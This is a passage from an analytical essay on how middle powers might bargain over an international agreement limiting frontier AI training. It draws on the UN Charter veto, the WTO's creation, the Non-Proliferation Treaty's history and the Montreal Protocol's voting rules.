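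The great powers answered that there would be no Charter without the veto. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, told the smaller states that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He then ripped up a copy of the draft in front of them. The committee rejected Australia's amendment by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions.

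More delegations supported the amendment or abstained than voted against it, so the great powers had hardly persuaded the conference that their veto was fair. But their warning was plausible, because the US Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations a generation earlier. A security organisation without the great powers would have been of little use, so the smaller states had to compare the Charter with no Charter. Most of them probably still gained from it, even though they had hoped for a better one. This case therefore differs from the one Gruber describes, because the smaller states didn't lose anything they already had.

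In the Uruguay Round, the trade talks that created the WTO, the United States and the European Community took away other states' existing right to their best tariff rates, which members of the old GATT had to give each other. In an earlier round, many developing countries had declined to sign separate codes on subjects such as subsidies without losing their tariff rights. They might have refused the new agreement on intellectual property in the same way.

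*In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg 2002) explains how the United States and the European Community stopped countries from refusing the WTO package while keeping their old GATT benefits. Both joined the WTO, whose single package included a new and legally separate version of GATT, and withdrew from the original. They then no longer had to give their best tariff rates to old GATT members that stayed out of the WTO. A developing country could still refuse the package, but it would then have had no GATT guarantee of access to the American and European markets. Guzman suggests that developing countries accepted TRIPS because they had no better alternative left, and the withdrawal explains why they had none.

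The United States and the European Community lost little by leaving the old GATT, because they kept their rights against each other under the new one. Founders of an AI agreement could do the same only if they were able to run the agreement among themselves and controlled something that outsiders need.

### What an outsider to an AI agreement would have

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit frontier training and ask a middle power to join. If their agreement fails, the middle power keeps the right to train frontier systems. It can also continue buying access to foreign models, though a foreign government may interrupt that access, as the United States did in June 2026.

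The right to train may be worth little to a single country. The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) thinks catching up would probably be too expensive for individual middle powers. ECFR's *Capability club* says the United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, and recommends that middle powers pool their resources. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates that a group of allied democracies could build its own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed. A country would need partners willing to pay in order to benefit from that option.

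If the agreement goes ahead without the middle power, the country keeps the right to train and still benefits from whatever safety the limit brings. But the members may refuse to sell it advanced chips or let it use their best models. How much this would hurt depends on how AI develops.

In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues (2026) argue that two variables matter most for a middle power. These are the speed of frontier progress and the "frontier premium", which is the gap between the strongest systems and cheaper substitutes such as open-source models. Together they give four scenarios: Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large because a few companies build systems that others can't easily copy. The United States then has the means and a reason to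 restrict access.

The table applies the two variables to the outside option. The entries are inferences from the variables, not Carnegie's own findings.

| Progress | Gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives | Position of a state outside the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large (Chokepoint World) | Poor and getting worse, so the threat of exclusion is strongest |
| Slow | Large | Poor, but with time to find partners or another supplier |
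| Fast | Small | Good access to AI, but little time to adapt to it or to defend against misuse |
| Slow | Small | Close to what members have, so the threat of exclusion is weak |

The gap is the easier variable to measure. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of capability. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch had estimated the lag at around three months.

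Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, still gives four months as the latest overall figure for the lag, but the lag differs between fields. For cyber capabilities, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, estimated four to seven months in summer 2026, down from six to ten in earlier tests. Epoch put it at six to seven months that October. The two institutes used different tests and models, so their figures don't show whether the lag grew between the summer and October.

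On these estimates, a country that lost access to closed models could still run systems about as good as the best of four to seven months earlier. That would probably be acceptable for a tax office or a hospital, but less so for a cyber defence agency facing attackers with the newest models. An opinion piece in the Hindustan Times argues that a group of middle powers could bargain for better terms by credibly threatening to switch to open-weight models, and a lag of a few months makes that threat easier to believe.

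A short lag can still make staying outside look better than it is. Epoch scores only the models it can test, so open models may be further behind the systems that developers keep to themselves. An outsider also needs chips to run an open model, and the agreement's members might control the supply. The leading open models in Epoch's May data, such as Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, come from Chinese companies. A country that relies on them needs those companies to keep publishing their models and the Chinese government to keep allowing it.

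The agreement itself would affect how far open models lag behind closed ones. If it froze closed models but left open developers free, open models might reach the limit within months, and excluded states would lose very little. If the United States and China also banned the release of open models above a certain level, outsiders would lose access to future ones, much as the old GATT's members lost their guaranteed tariffs, though the copies they had already downloaded would keep working. A negotiator therefore has to estimate what exclusion would deny a state from the lag expected under the draft agreement, rather than from today's lag.

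### States that control a bottleneck

Some middle powers make something that frontier developers can't easily get elsewhere. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. If the Netherlands stayed out of an agreement and let ASML sell its machines freely, other outsiders could eventually get the chips the agreement was meant to deny them.

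A state that controls a bottleneck has a higher p, the probability that its refusal stops the regime. Suppose two countries both value no regime at 10, membership at 7 and exclusion at 4. The first controls no bottleneck, and its refusal has a 5% chance of stopping the regime. Refusing has an expected value of 4.3, so it joins. The second makes essential equipment, and its refusal has an 80% chance of stopping the regime. Refusing has an expected value of 8.8, so it will refuse unless the members add benefits worth at least 1.8.

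A bottleneck also protects its owner if the agreement goes ahead, because the members will hesitate to cut off a supplier they need. Winter-Levy and his colleagues consider this leverage valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable where AI poses the greatest risks to a middle power's economic and political position. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* is more pessimistic about middle powers, which may fall further behind the great powers, but it expects the leading powers to keep depending on other countries' resources.

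Few countries can quickly gain control of a supply-chain bottleneck. Chatham House advises middle powers that already have industrial strengths in one part of the supply chain to specialise in it. Using the leverage is risky too, because a supplier that withholds equipment loses sales and encourages its customers to develop a substitute. The United States can also apply its export rules to some foreign-made equipment that relies on American technology, and it has drawn several supplier states into Pax Silica, its partnership on AI supply chains.

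A country can also mistake dependence for leverage. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, argues against building Europe's industrial strategy around integration with American frontier developers because she expects this would make Europe more dependent on them. Her criticism applies less to a company like ASML, whose customers have no other supplier. To tell dependence from leverage, a negotiator can ask which side would suffer more in the first year after a break and which could replace the other sooner.

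### How long pressure lasts

Fear of exclusion can get a government to sign an agreement, but it keeps the government in only while it would be worse off outside, as Malaysia's wavering over its US trade deal suggests. Smaller states have accepted the Security Council veto for eight decades partly because leaving the United Nations has never become attractive. Access to the American and European markets also stayed valuable for decades after the Uruguay Round.

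What a state loses by being excluded from AI could change much faster. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* says American leadership gives the United States a "narrow—and likely diminishing—window" to shape how the technology spreads. Pressure may shorten that window by giving other states a reason to look for alternatives. Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026) presents the June cut-off as the kind of control that independent capital is used to get around, and reports that Gulf sovereign wealth funds put more than $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025. That spending came before the cut-off, so it can't have been a reaction to it, but it shows that some outsiders can afford to build alternatives.

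A rival supplier could improve a state's prospects outside an agreement sooner than new investment would. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht expects that China may offer to install AI infrastructure in countries that failed to secure their own, which would make them dependent on China for the long term. An agreement that included China could prevent this, but only while China had more to gain from the agreement than from selling to states outside it.

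In the numerical example, the state joined because membership was worth 7 and exclusion only 4. If it later finds another supplier and exclusion no longer harms it, being outside is again worth about 10, as it was before the regime existed. The members would then have to add benefits worth at least 3 to keep it in.

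## The nuclear non-proliferation treaty as a test of accepted exclusion

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) allows five states to have nuclear weapons and forbids its other members to acquire them. It took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Only North Korea has withdrawn. Because most of the world's states have accepted this ban on a major military capability for decades, the NPT is the closest precedent for a lasting ban on training frontier AI.

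### The terms of the exchange

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (text from the UN disarmament office, UNODA) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so, and Russia later took the Soviet Union's place. No other state can now qualify, however rich or strong it becomes. This is like Przeworski's coin toss with a coin that always lands in the incumbent's favour.

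In Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help other states make them. In Article II, all other members promise not to make or receive nuclear weapons, or seek help making them.

Article III adds inspections, known as safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the nuclear material in each non-weapon state's peaceful activities to make sure none of it goes into bombs. The five weapon states do not have to accept inspections. Members may export nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-weapon states only under safeguards.

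The main compensation is in Article IV, which confirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and requires members that can help others develop it to do so. Article V also offered cheap access to nuclear explosions for civil engineering projects such as digging canals, but non-weapon states never used it. Negotiators should therefore be wary of compensation whose value depends on a technical forecast.

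Article VI obliges all parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline, and no body is responsible for deciding whether the five nuclear-weapon states have complied. The ban on other states acquiring nuclear weapons is much firmer, since it applies from the day a state joins and inspectors check compliance.

Article X lets a state leave the treaty if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain these events and give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council. Article VIII requires any amendment to win a majority of all parties, including each of the five nuclear-weapon states, so the excluded states cannot remove the ban by themselves. But other members cannot tighten the ban on an excluded state by outvoting it, because amendments bind only the states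 that ratify them and the treaty has no council with power to extend the ban. The excluded states therefore gave up a capability but kept control over their later obligations, whereas the government in the imagined AI agreement would give up both.

### Why most states signed

The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty's text in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to the American Society of International Law's reprint, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). Most of the supporters had neither the industry nor any plan to build a bomb, so the ban took away an option they didn't expect to use.

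They also gained from each other's promises. Suppose the option to build a bomb is worth V to a state, a rival's bomb would do it harm worth H, and the treaty lowers the probability that the rival builds one by q. The state prefers the treaty to having no treaty if

qH > V

With invented values of 10 for H and 2 for V, a treaty that cuts the rival's chance of building a bomb from 50% to 10% is worth 4 to the state, which gives up 2 by joining. If the rival stays outside and the treaty doesn't restrain it, q is close to zero and the state loses by joining. Pakistan's position fits this reasoning. It voted for the text in 1968 but never joined, and for many years it said it would join only if India did.

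Alliances lowered V for another group of states. NATO members, Japan and South Korea already had American protection, so a bomb of their own would have added less to their security. The United States could also threaten to withdraw that protection. South Korea had begun secret work on a bomb in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops from the country. It ratified the treaty in 1975 under foreign pressure. Early the next year it cancelled the purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium, after American officials warned that the purchase would endanger its wider relationship with the United States. The Soviet Union also pressed its allies to join the treaty.

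It is hard to tell how much each of these causes mattered, because they often acted on the same government. Researchers have tried to separate some of them statistically by comparing countries' access to nuclear technology, rivalries, military disputes and treaty membership. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts 13 quantitative studies of the link between the treaty and proliferation, with varying results. It also questions whether statistics can identify the treaty's effect at all. States that didn't want nuclear weapons were the most willing to join, so members would probably have built fewer bombs than non-members even if the treaty had no effect.

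In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, who compiled the summary of studies that CSIS uses, tried to account for differences in states' preferences before they joined the treaty. They still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is some evidence that the treaty restrains its members, but it depends on how accurately the study measured what governments wanted before joining. The study also doesn't establish why any particular government signed.

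CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* gives two explanations of how the treaty could work. Inspections reduce uncertainty about what other states are doing and give states more to lose by cheating, and domestic politics can push a government to comply. It adds that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. Some members have tried, including Iraq, whose large secret programme inspectors discovered after the 1991 Gulf War.

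States have therefore accepted less sacrifice than the number of members suggests. The harder test is the countries that could have built a bomb or already had one.

### How the treaty's authors won over capable states

West Germany, Italy and Japan had the industry to build nuclear weapons and objected strongly to the draft treaty. West Germany had already promised its allies in 1954 that it wouldn't make nuclear weapons on its territory, so many of its complaints were about other consequences of the ban. Former chancellor Konrad Adenauer compared the treaty to the Morgenthau Plan, an American wartime proposal to strip Germany of its heavy industry.

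One complaint was that foreign inspectors might learn industrial secrets in West German and Japanese plants, while competitors in the weapon states faced no inspections. In December 1967 the United States and Britain offered to open their civil nuclear plants to the IAEA. The negotiators also wrote Article III so that states could agree safeguards with the IAEA as a group. This let the members of Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, keep their own inspection system and have the IAEA check its work. Japan later sought equally favourable treatment.

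The other main complaint was that the ban would never end. The first joint American and Soviet draft, of August 1967, set no end date. Italy proposed a fixed term, after which the treaty would continue only for states that hadn't given notice to leave. The two superpowers rejected automatic expiry but agreed to an initial term of 25 years. A conference would then decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. They also accepted a conference after five years to review how the treaty was working, and the option of another every five years after that.

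This compromise gave the excluded states one important decision they could win, because they would be a large majority of the parties in 1995. Until then, their governments could tell their parliaments that they hadn't accepted an inferior status permanently. But the treaty did not list immediate termination among the conference's choices, so the excluded states had less power than an ordinary expiry date would have given them.

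The three countries still moved slowly. Italy and West Germany signed in 1969 and Japan in 1970, but none ratified until 1975 or 1976, after they had settled the inspection arrangements. Their case suggests that negotiators can sometimes meet a capable state's objections without giving it the forbidden capability. It helped that all three had American protection and that none was determined to build a bomb.

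### Four states that made different choices

India was among the 21 states that abstained when the General Assembly voted on the treaty, according to the roll call published by the IAEA. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, and the treaty would let China keep its weapons. India had no nuclear ally. In 1968 the Security Council passed a resolution welcoming promises by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to seek immediate Council action if anyone attacked a non-nuclear member of the treaty with nuclear weapons. But any permanent member could veto that action, and the government in Beijing gained a veto when it took over China's permanent seat in 1971.

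Joining would therefore have left India permanently weaker than China and without a reliable protector. Staying out preserved its freedom to build a bomb, though suppliers might restrict its access to nuclear technology. The Stimson Center also considers domestic politics and prestige as possible reasons for India's refusal. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters tightened their rules, and India spent about three decades largely cut off from civil nuclear trade.

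In 2008 the nuclear exporters made an exception for India at the request of the United States, which wanted closer ties with it. India got much of the civil trade that Article IV offers without giving up its weapons. The exception improved India's position outside the treaty and gave other governments a reason to doubt that refusing to join would always hurt them.

South Africa voted for the text of the non-proliferation treaty in 1968 but didn't join, and it went on to build six bombs. Its white minority government feared Soviet-backed forces in southern Africa and expected no outside help. By 1990 Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the weapons had become an obstacle to normal relations. South Africa dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. The terms hadn't changed since 1970, but membership had become more useful to South Africa than it had been, and the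 bombs less so. Some observers also suspect that the outgoing government didn't want a government led by the African National Congress to inherit the bombs.

Argentina and Brazil both abstained in 1968. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear plants, so each had good evidence of its neighbour's restraint by the time it joined the treaty, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

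Ukraine inherited nearly 2,000 strategic nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, although Moscow kept control of the launch systems. If Ukraine had tried to keep the weapons, it would have needed time and money to gain full control of them while facing hostility from Russia and the United States. Joining the treaty would bring recognition, American aid, reactor fuel and promises about its security. Ukraine acceded on 5 December 1994, the same day that Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum.

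In the memorandum, the three states promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to seek Security Council action if someone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. Ukraine had wanted guarantees, but it received "assurances", which didn't oblige anyone to fight for it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The United States and Britain sent weapons and imposed sanctions, although the memorandum didn't require either.

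Russia's promise suffered from a commitment problem, meaning that Russia would later have both the power and a reason to break it. Ukraine had shipped its last warhead to Russia by mid-1996 and had nothing left to withhold if Russia broke its word. The fuel deal was more reliable because Russia supplied fuel in stages as Ukraine handed over warheads, so either side could stop if the other did. Nobody can know whether Ukraine could have kept its weapons through the crisis of the 1990s, or whether keeping them would have prevented invasion. But a security promise is worth little if it comes from the state that the recipient fears and no third party is bound to enforce it.

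North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 under pressure from the Soviet Union, which had offered to supply power reactors but never delivered them. Inspectors then found signs that North Korea had understated how much plutonium it had produced, and in March 1993 it gave notice to withdraw. It suspended the notice a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In 1994 the United States promised two reactors and regular deliveries of fuel oil in return for a freeze on North Korea's nuclear programme, but that deal collapsed in 2002.

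In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. It expected weapons to deter an American attack. It lost little by leaving, because the new reactors were unfinished and it had few commercial ties for others to cut. The Security Council didn't impose sanctions until 2006, the year North Korea launched missiles and carried out its first nuclear test. The other parties have never formally agreed on whether North Korea is still a member, which is why some sources list 190 parties and others 191.

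The ban was the same for all four countries. Their choices differed mainly because of the threats they faced and what they could get outside the treaty. The disarmament pledge mattered in India's arguments, but it doesn't explain why South Africa or Ukraine joined.

### What the excluded states got for the 1995 extension

The conference to decide the treaty's future met in New York in April 1995. The weapon states and their allies wanted to extend the treaty indefinitely. Some developing countries preferred a series of fixed periods, because a weapon state that needed votes for each renewal would have more reason to disarm. Supporters of indefinite extension had a majority, but a divided vote would have weakened the treaty, so they negotiated a package with the doubters.

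On 11 May 1995 the conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. It also adopted a stronger review process and a set of disarmament aims, as South Africa had proposed. The aims included a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996, early negotiations to end production of fissile material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals. In a separate resolution, the conference called for a zone in the Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Arab states had insisted on this resolution because Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, had not joined the treaty.

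States completed the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never taken effect because it still lacks several required ratifications. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Negotiators have not produced a treaty on fissile material. The Middle East still has no zone free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and the 2015 NPT review ended without agreement because of a dispute about a conference on creating one.

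Nuclear arsenals have shrunk since the mid-1980s, when the world had about 70,000 warheads. The Straits Times' *UN nuclear non-proliferation talks fail* gives a total of 12,241 in January 2025. But the end of the Cold War explains much of that fall, and some countries are now increasing their stockpiles. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. According to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026), this left the two countries without binding limits for the first time since 1972.

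In 1995 the excluded states gave up their only scheduled decision on the treaty's future, while most of the promises they received depended on what the weapon states did later. This is close to Przeworski's warning about a side that no longer needs its rival's agreement. Extending the treaty for a series of fixed terms might not have produced more disarmament, because a majority of states could hardly have threatened to end a treaty that protected them from proliferation. But the excluded states can still refuse new burdens. Brazil and Egypt, for example, haven't accepted the stricter inspection agreement that the IAEA introduced in 1997.

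### Dissent from inside the treaty

Many excluded states eventually wrote a treaty of their own. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which took effect in January 2021. It bans developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. Members also may not host other states' nuclear weapons, which makes the treaty hard for some American allies to join. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part in the negotiations, and it voted against the text.

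The TPNW imposes no new weapons restriction on most of its members, because they had already given up nuclear weapons under the NPT. It removes the NPT's exemption for the five nuclear-weapon states, but it binds only states that join, and no nuclear-armed state has. Its first review conference ended on 4 December 2026. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that the treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, and that all nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the meeting.

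Members of the TPNW didn't leave the NPT in protest. At the TPNW's first review conference, they affirmed that the two treaties complement each other, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*. They apparently still value the restraint that the NPT imposes on their neighbours, while rejecting the privileges it gives the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. South Africa, a former nuclear power, presided over the meeting. The parties agreed on a UN-managed programme to help people harmed by nuclear tests but postponed setting up a trust fund for it. Organised dissent has produced new legal rules and some practical work, but no direct restriction on a state that has nuclear weapons.

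The NPT's own review conference had failed six months earlier, the third in a row to do so. After four weeks of talks in New York, its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, announced on 22 May 2026 that there was no consensus on a final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces the breakdown largely to a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the association that the United States insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the document no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iran's inspected nuclear sites.

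Viet then tried to save an agreement on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked it, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). A general revolt by the excluded states did not cause the failures in 2022 and 2015 either. A state with nuclear weapons prevented consensus both times. Russia objected in 2022 to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant, and the United States blocked the 2015 text over the Middle East.

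Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, argues that blaming the lack of consensus on the dispute over Iran hides the shortcomings of the draft itself. Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) blames the five nuclear-weapon states for the lack of meaningful new steps on disarmament. According to the United Nations account of the drafts, negotiators removed or weakened language on the urgency of disarmament, the expansion of arsenals, promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely. That principle was the excluded states' main defence against the view that they had accepted permanent inequality in 1995.

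*A Broken Bargain?*, from the British security think tank BASIC, describes how states increasingly interpret the treaty's obligations as separate duties, although the original bargain tied the ban on acquiring nuclear weapons to disarmament and peaceful use. After the conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to expect others to keep the ban while neglecting disarmament themselves. She added that the treaty's legal obligations remained in force. The next review conference is due in 2031.

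Iran is now the state most likely to follow North Korea out of the treaty. The IAEA's board has found it in breach of its safeguards agreement, and the United States accuses it of enriching uranium to levels with no civilian purpose. The United States and Israel attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with it again in February 2026. During that war, a group of Iranian legislators introduced a bill to withdraw under Article X. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* quotes a parliamentary spokesman complaining that membership "has brought us no benefit", because it had not protected Iran from attack.

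The newspaper is close to the Iranian state, and the bill may have been a bargaining threat. Parliament was still debating withdrawal in mid-November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026) reported that on 23 November the chairman of parliament's security committee said members had registered bills and could pass one quickly, but only after the country's leadership made a decision. If Iran leaves, its belief that membership no longer makes it safer will probably have mattered more than broken disarmament promises.

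### How far the comparison with AI holds

A ban on frontier AI might be easier to enforce than the nuclear ban in one respect. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that training a frontier system takes large, visible facilities and scarce chips. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of civil and military equipment that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield uses these facts to argue for an AI agreement modelled partly on the NPT. He accepts that his case would be weaker if better algorithms or training spread across many sites made concentrated computing power less important.

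The NPT was acceptable partly because of enforcement, but also because states rarely needed a nuclear bomb to become prosperous. West Germany and Japan built two of the world's largest economies without one, and a country that wanted nuclear electricity could still have reactors. In the formula above, V was mostly security and prestige. Frontier AI may affect medicine, industry, public services and defence, so a government that gives up the right to build it could lose much more.

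An AI agreement could reduce this loss by letting excluded states use frontier systems that they are barred from building, much as Article IV allows reactors but not bombs. Such access would probably be less secure than access to nuclear power, because a foreign company or government can cut off an AI model in minutes. A reactor stands on its owner's territory and can run for months on the fuel already inside it, and an international fuel bank offers some protection if a supplier refuses to sell more.

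Excluded states' promises to each other would also be worth less. Argentina had reason to fear a Brazilian bomb, but few countries today expect a neighbour to train a frontier AI system. Suppose that an AI ban lowers the chance that a rival builds one by only 5 percentage points. If H is still 10 and V is still 2, a state gains 0.5 from the ban and gives up 2, for a net loss of 1.5. If V rises to 5 because of AI's economic uses, the net loss is 4.5. A state might still gain if the agreement also bound the frontier states and made their systems safer, but a ban on the excluded states alone wouldn't provide that benefit.

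The NPT also has a simple test for who belongs to the privileged group, which is whether a state had exploded a nuclear device by the cut-off date. AI has no equivalent event. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that most treaty proposals regulate models trained with more than a certain number of computing operations. The proposed limits differ by a factor of 10,000, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. They would also need repeated revision, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power. One proposal would review the limit every year, and some researchers suggest revising it every couple of months. Whoever revised the limit could widen the ban after a state had joined, a risk that NPT members largely did not face.

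Even the nuclear treaty hasn't fully separated civil from military technology. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and this overlap is central to the dispute with Iran. With AI, the overlap extends to the product itself. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software for engineers to repair can also find them for an attacker. Inspectors can count warheads and weigh uranium, but they can't tell what an AI system is for from the amount of computation used to train it.

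Software is also much easier to copy than a bomb. South Africa dismantled its six weapons and let inspectors account for the uranium from them. If a country promises to delete a stolen or downloaded model, inspectors have no comparable way to confirm that no copies remain. Copies could also leave other states less time to respond to a withdrawal. A state that leaves the NPT without any weapons-grade material may need years to build an arsenal, but one that leaves an AI agreement with a copy of a frontier model and enough chips to run it could start using the forbidden capability the same day.

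## Choosing voting rules for states that would always be outvoted

States without nuclear weapons could accept the NPT partly because it has no council that can widen the ban on them. Negotiators of an AI agreement will find that hard to copy, because a limit on computing power needs regular revision. The voting rule for those revisions determines which members will always be outvoted. Drafters can protect any group of states from this, but each group they protect can then block decisions that the others need.

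### One council under different rules

Suppose a council of 20 states has 2 frontier states, 8 middle powers and 10 others, and assume for now that each group votes as a bloc.

Under unanimity, no state has to accept a decision it opposes. But a single refusal keeps the existing rules in force, which hurts states that need the rules to change. If a dangerous capability appeared below the agreed training limit, one government could stop the other 19 from lowering the limit.

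If each state has one vote and a decision needs two-thirds, or 14 of the 20 votes, the two frontier states can't block anything. The eight middle powers can, and so can the ten remaining states. Together those two groups have 18 votes and can pass whatever they agree on. The frontier states' votes never affect the result, so they are the permanent losers in an agreement that mainly regulates their own companies. They would probably refuse to join. Even if they joined, they might not comply, as some members of the European Union didn't after a majority outvoted them on relocating refugees in 2015.

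Weighted votes favour the frontier states instead. Organisations that handle their members' money, such as the IMF, often use them. Suppose that, of 100 votes, the frontier states together hold 60, the eight middle powers 30 and the ten other states 10. With a simple majority, the frontier states decide alone. If a decision needs two-thirds, they need the support of either other group. The ten other states would bring the total to 70, so the middle powers still can't block a measure that everyone else supports. The frontier states can therefore work with whichever group asks for less.

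All this assumes that the two frontier states agree. If they split 30 votes to 30 under a simple majority rule, the middle powers decide the outcome. A weighted council led by two rivals might thus give middle powers real influence when the rivals disagree, but the rivals might well agree to ban everyone else from frontier training.

Raising the threshold to three-quarters would let the middle powers block decisions, because their 30 votes exceed a quarter of the total. But each frontier state also has 30 votes, so each would gain a veto too. The United States has such a veto in practice at the IMF, where the most important decisions need 85% of the votes and it holds about 16%.

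Drafters can also give vetoes to named states, as the UN Charter does for the Security Council's five permanent members. A substantive decision there needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto. The Philippine delegate Carlos Romulo defended this arrangement in 1945 by arguing that one vote per state gave each Icelander the voting power of 1,120 Americans (quoted in Payton 2010, *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations*). Payton replies that an argument from population would have given India, Indonesia and Brazil more voting rights than Britain or France. The Council's vetoes are also very hard to remove, because all five permanent members must ratify any amendment to the Charter.

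The remaining option, group majorities, requires a majority within each of several named groups of states. In the example, a decision would need the votes of both frontier states, five of the eight middle powers and six of the ten others. The table shows which groups can block a decision under each rule if their members vote together.

| Voting rule | Frontier states (2) | Middle powers (8) | Others (10) |
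|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each, 11 of 20 needed | No | No | Yes |
| One vote each, 14 of 20 needed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted 60/30/10, more than half needed | Yes, and they can decide alone | No | No |
| Weighted, two-thirds needed | Yes | No | No |
| Weighted, three-quarters needed | Yes, and so can each alone | Yes | No |
| 14 of 20, plus a veto for each frontier state | Yes, and so can each alone | Yes | Yes |
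| Majority within every group | Yes, and so can each alone | Yes | Yes |
| Unanimity | Each state alone | Each state alone | Each state alone |

Requiring a majority in each group gives the three groups equal power to block a decision, but it gives individual states unequal power. The two frontier states must both agree to form a majority, so either can block a decision alone, while blocking one takes four middle powers or five of the other states.

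Requiring a majority in every group as well as two-thirds of all states would block more proposals. As a rough estimate, if the 20 states voted independently rather than in blocs and each supported 80% of proposals, a plain two-thirds rule would pass about 91% of proposals, two-thirds plus a majority in every group about 58%, and unanimity about 1%. Most of the drop from 91% to 58% comes from the frontier pair, because a majority of two states means both, and both would support a proposal only 64% of the time.

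Rewording the group rule can recover most of that loss. If a proposal fails only when a majority of some group votes against it, a lone frontier state can no longer block it, and about 88% of proposals pass. Real governments don't vote independently, and negotiators redraft proposals that are about to fail, so only the direction of these results is reliable. The United States and China might reject the new wording, since either could be bound by a decision that its rival supported.

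### The Montreal Protocol's double majority

The parties to the Montreal Protocol chose group majorities for a task much like updating a training limit. The protocol sets schedules for phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the parties can tighten those schedules as the science develops. They must first make every effort to reach consensus and may vote only as a last resort, according to the text in Pick-upau's *Montreal Protocol*.

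Under the original 1987 rule, such a vote passed only if two-thirds of the parties present and voting supported it and those supporters accounted for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. The second requirement worked like weighted voting. Industrialised countries used most of the chemicals, so a few large consumers could block a decision. Developing countries could block one only by gathering more than a third of the votes.

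In June 1990 the parties met in London and replaced the consumption test. The new rule, set out in UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990), kept the two-thirds requirement and also required a majority of the developing parties and a majority of all other parties. The two groups could now block decisions on equal terms, regardless of how much of the chemicals their members consumed.

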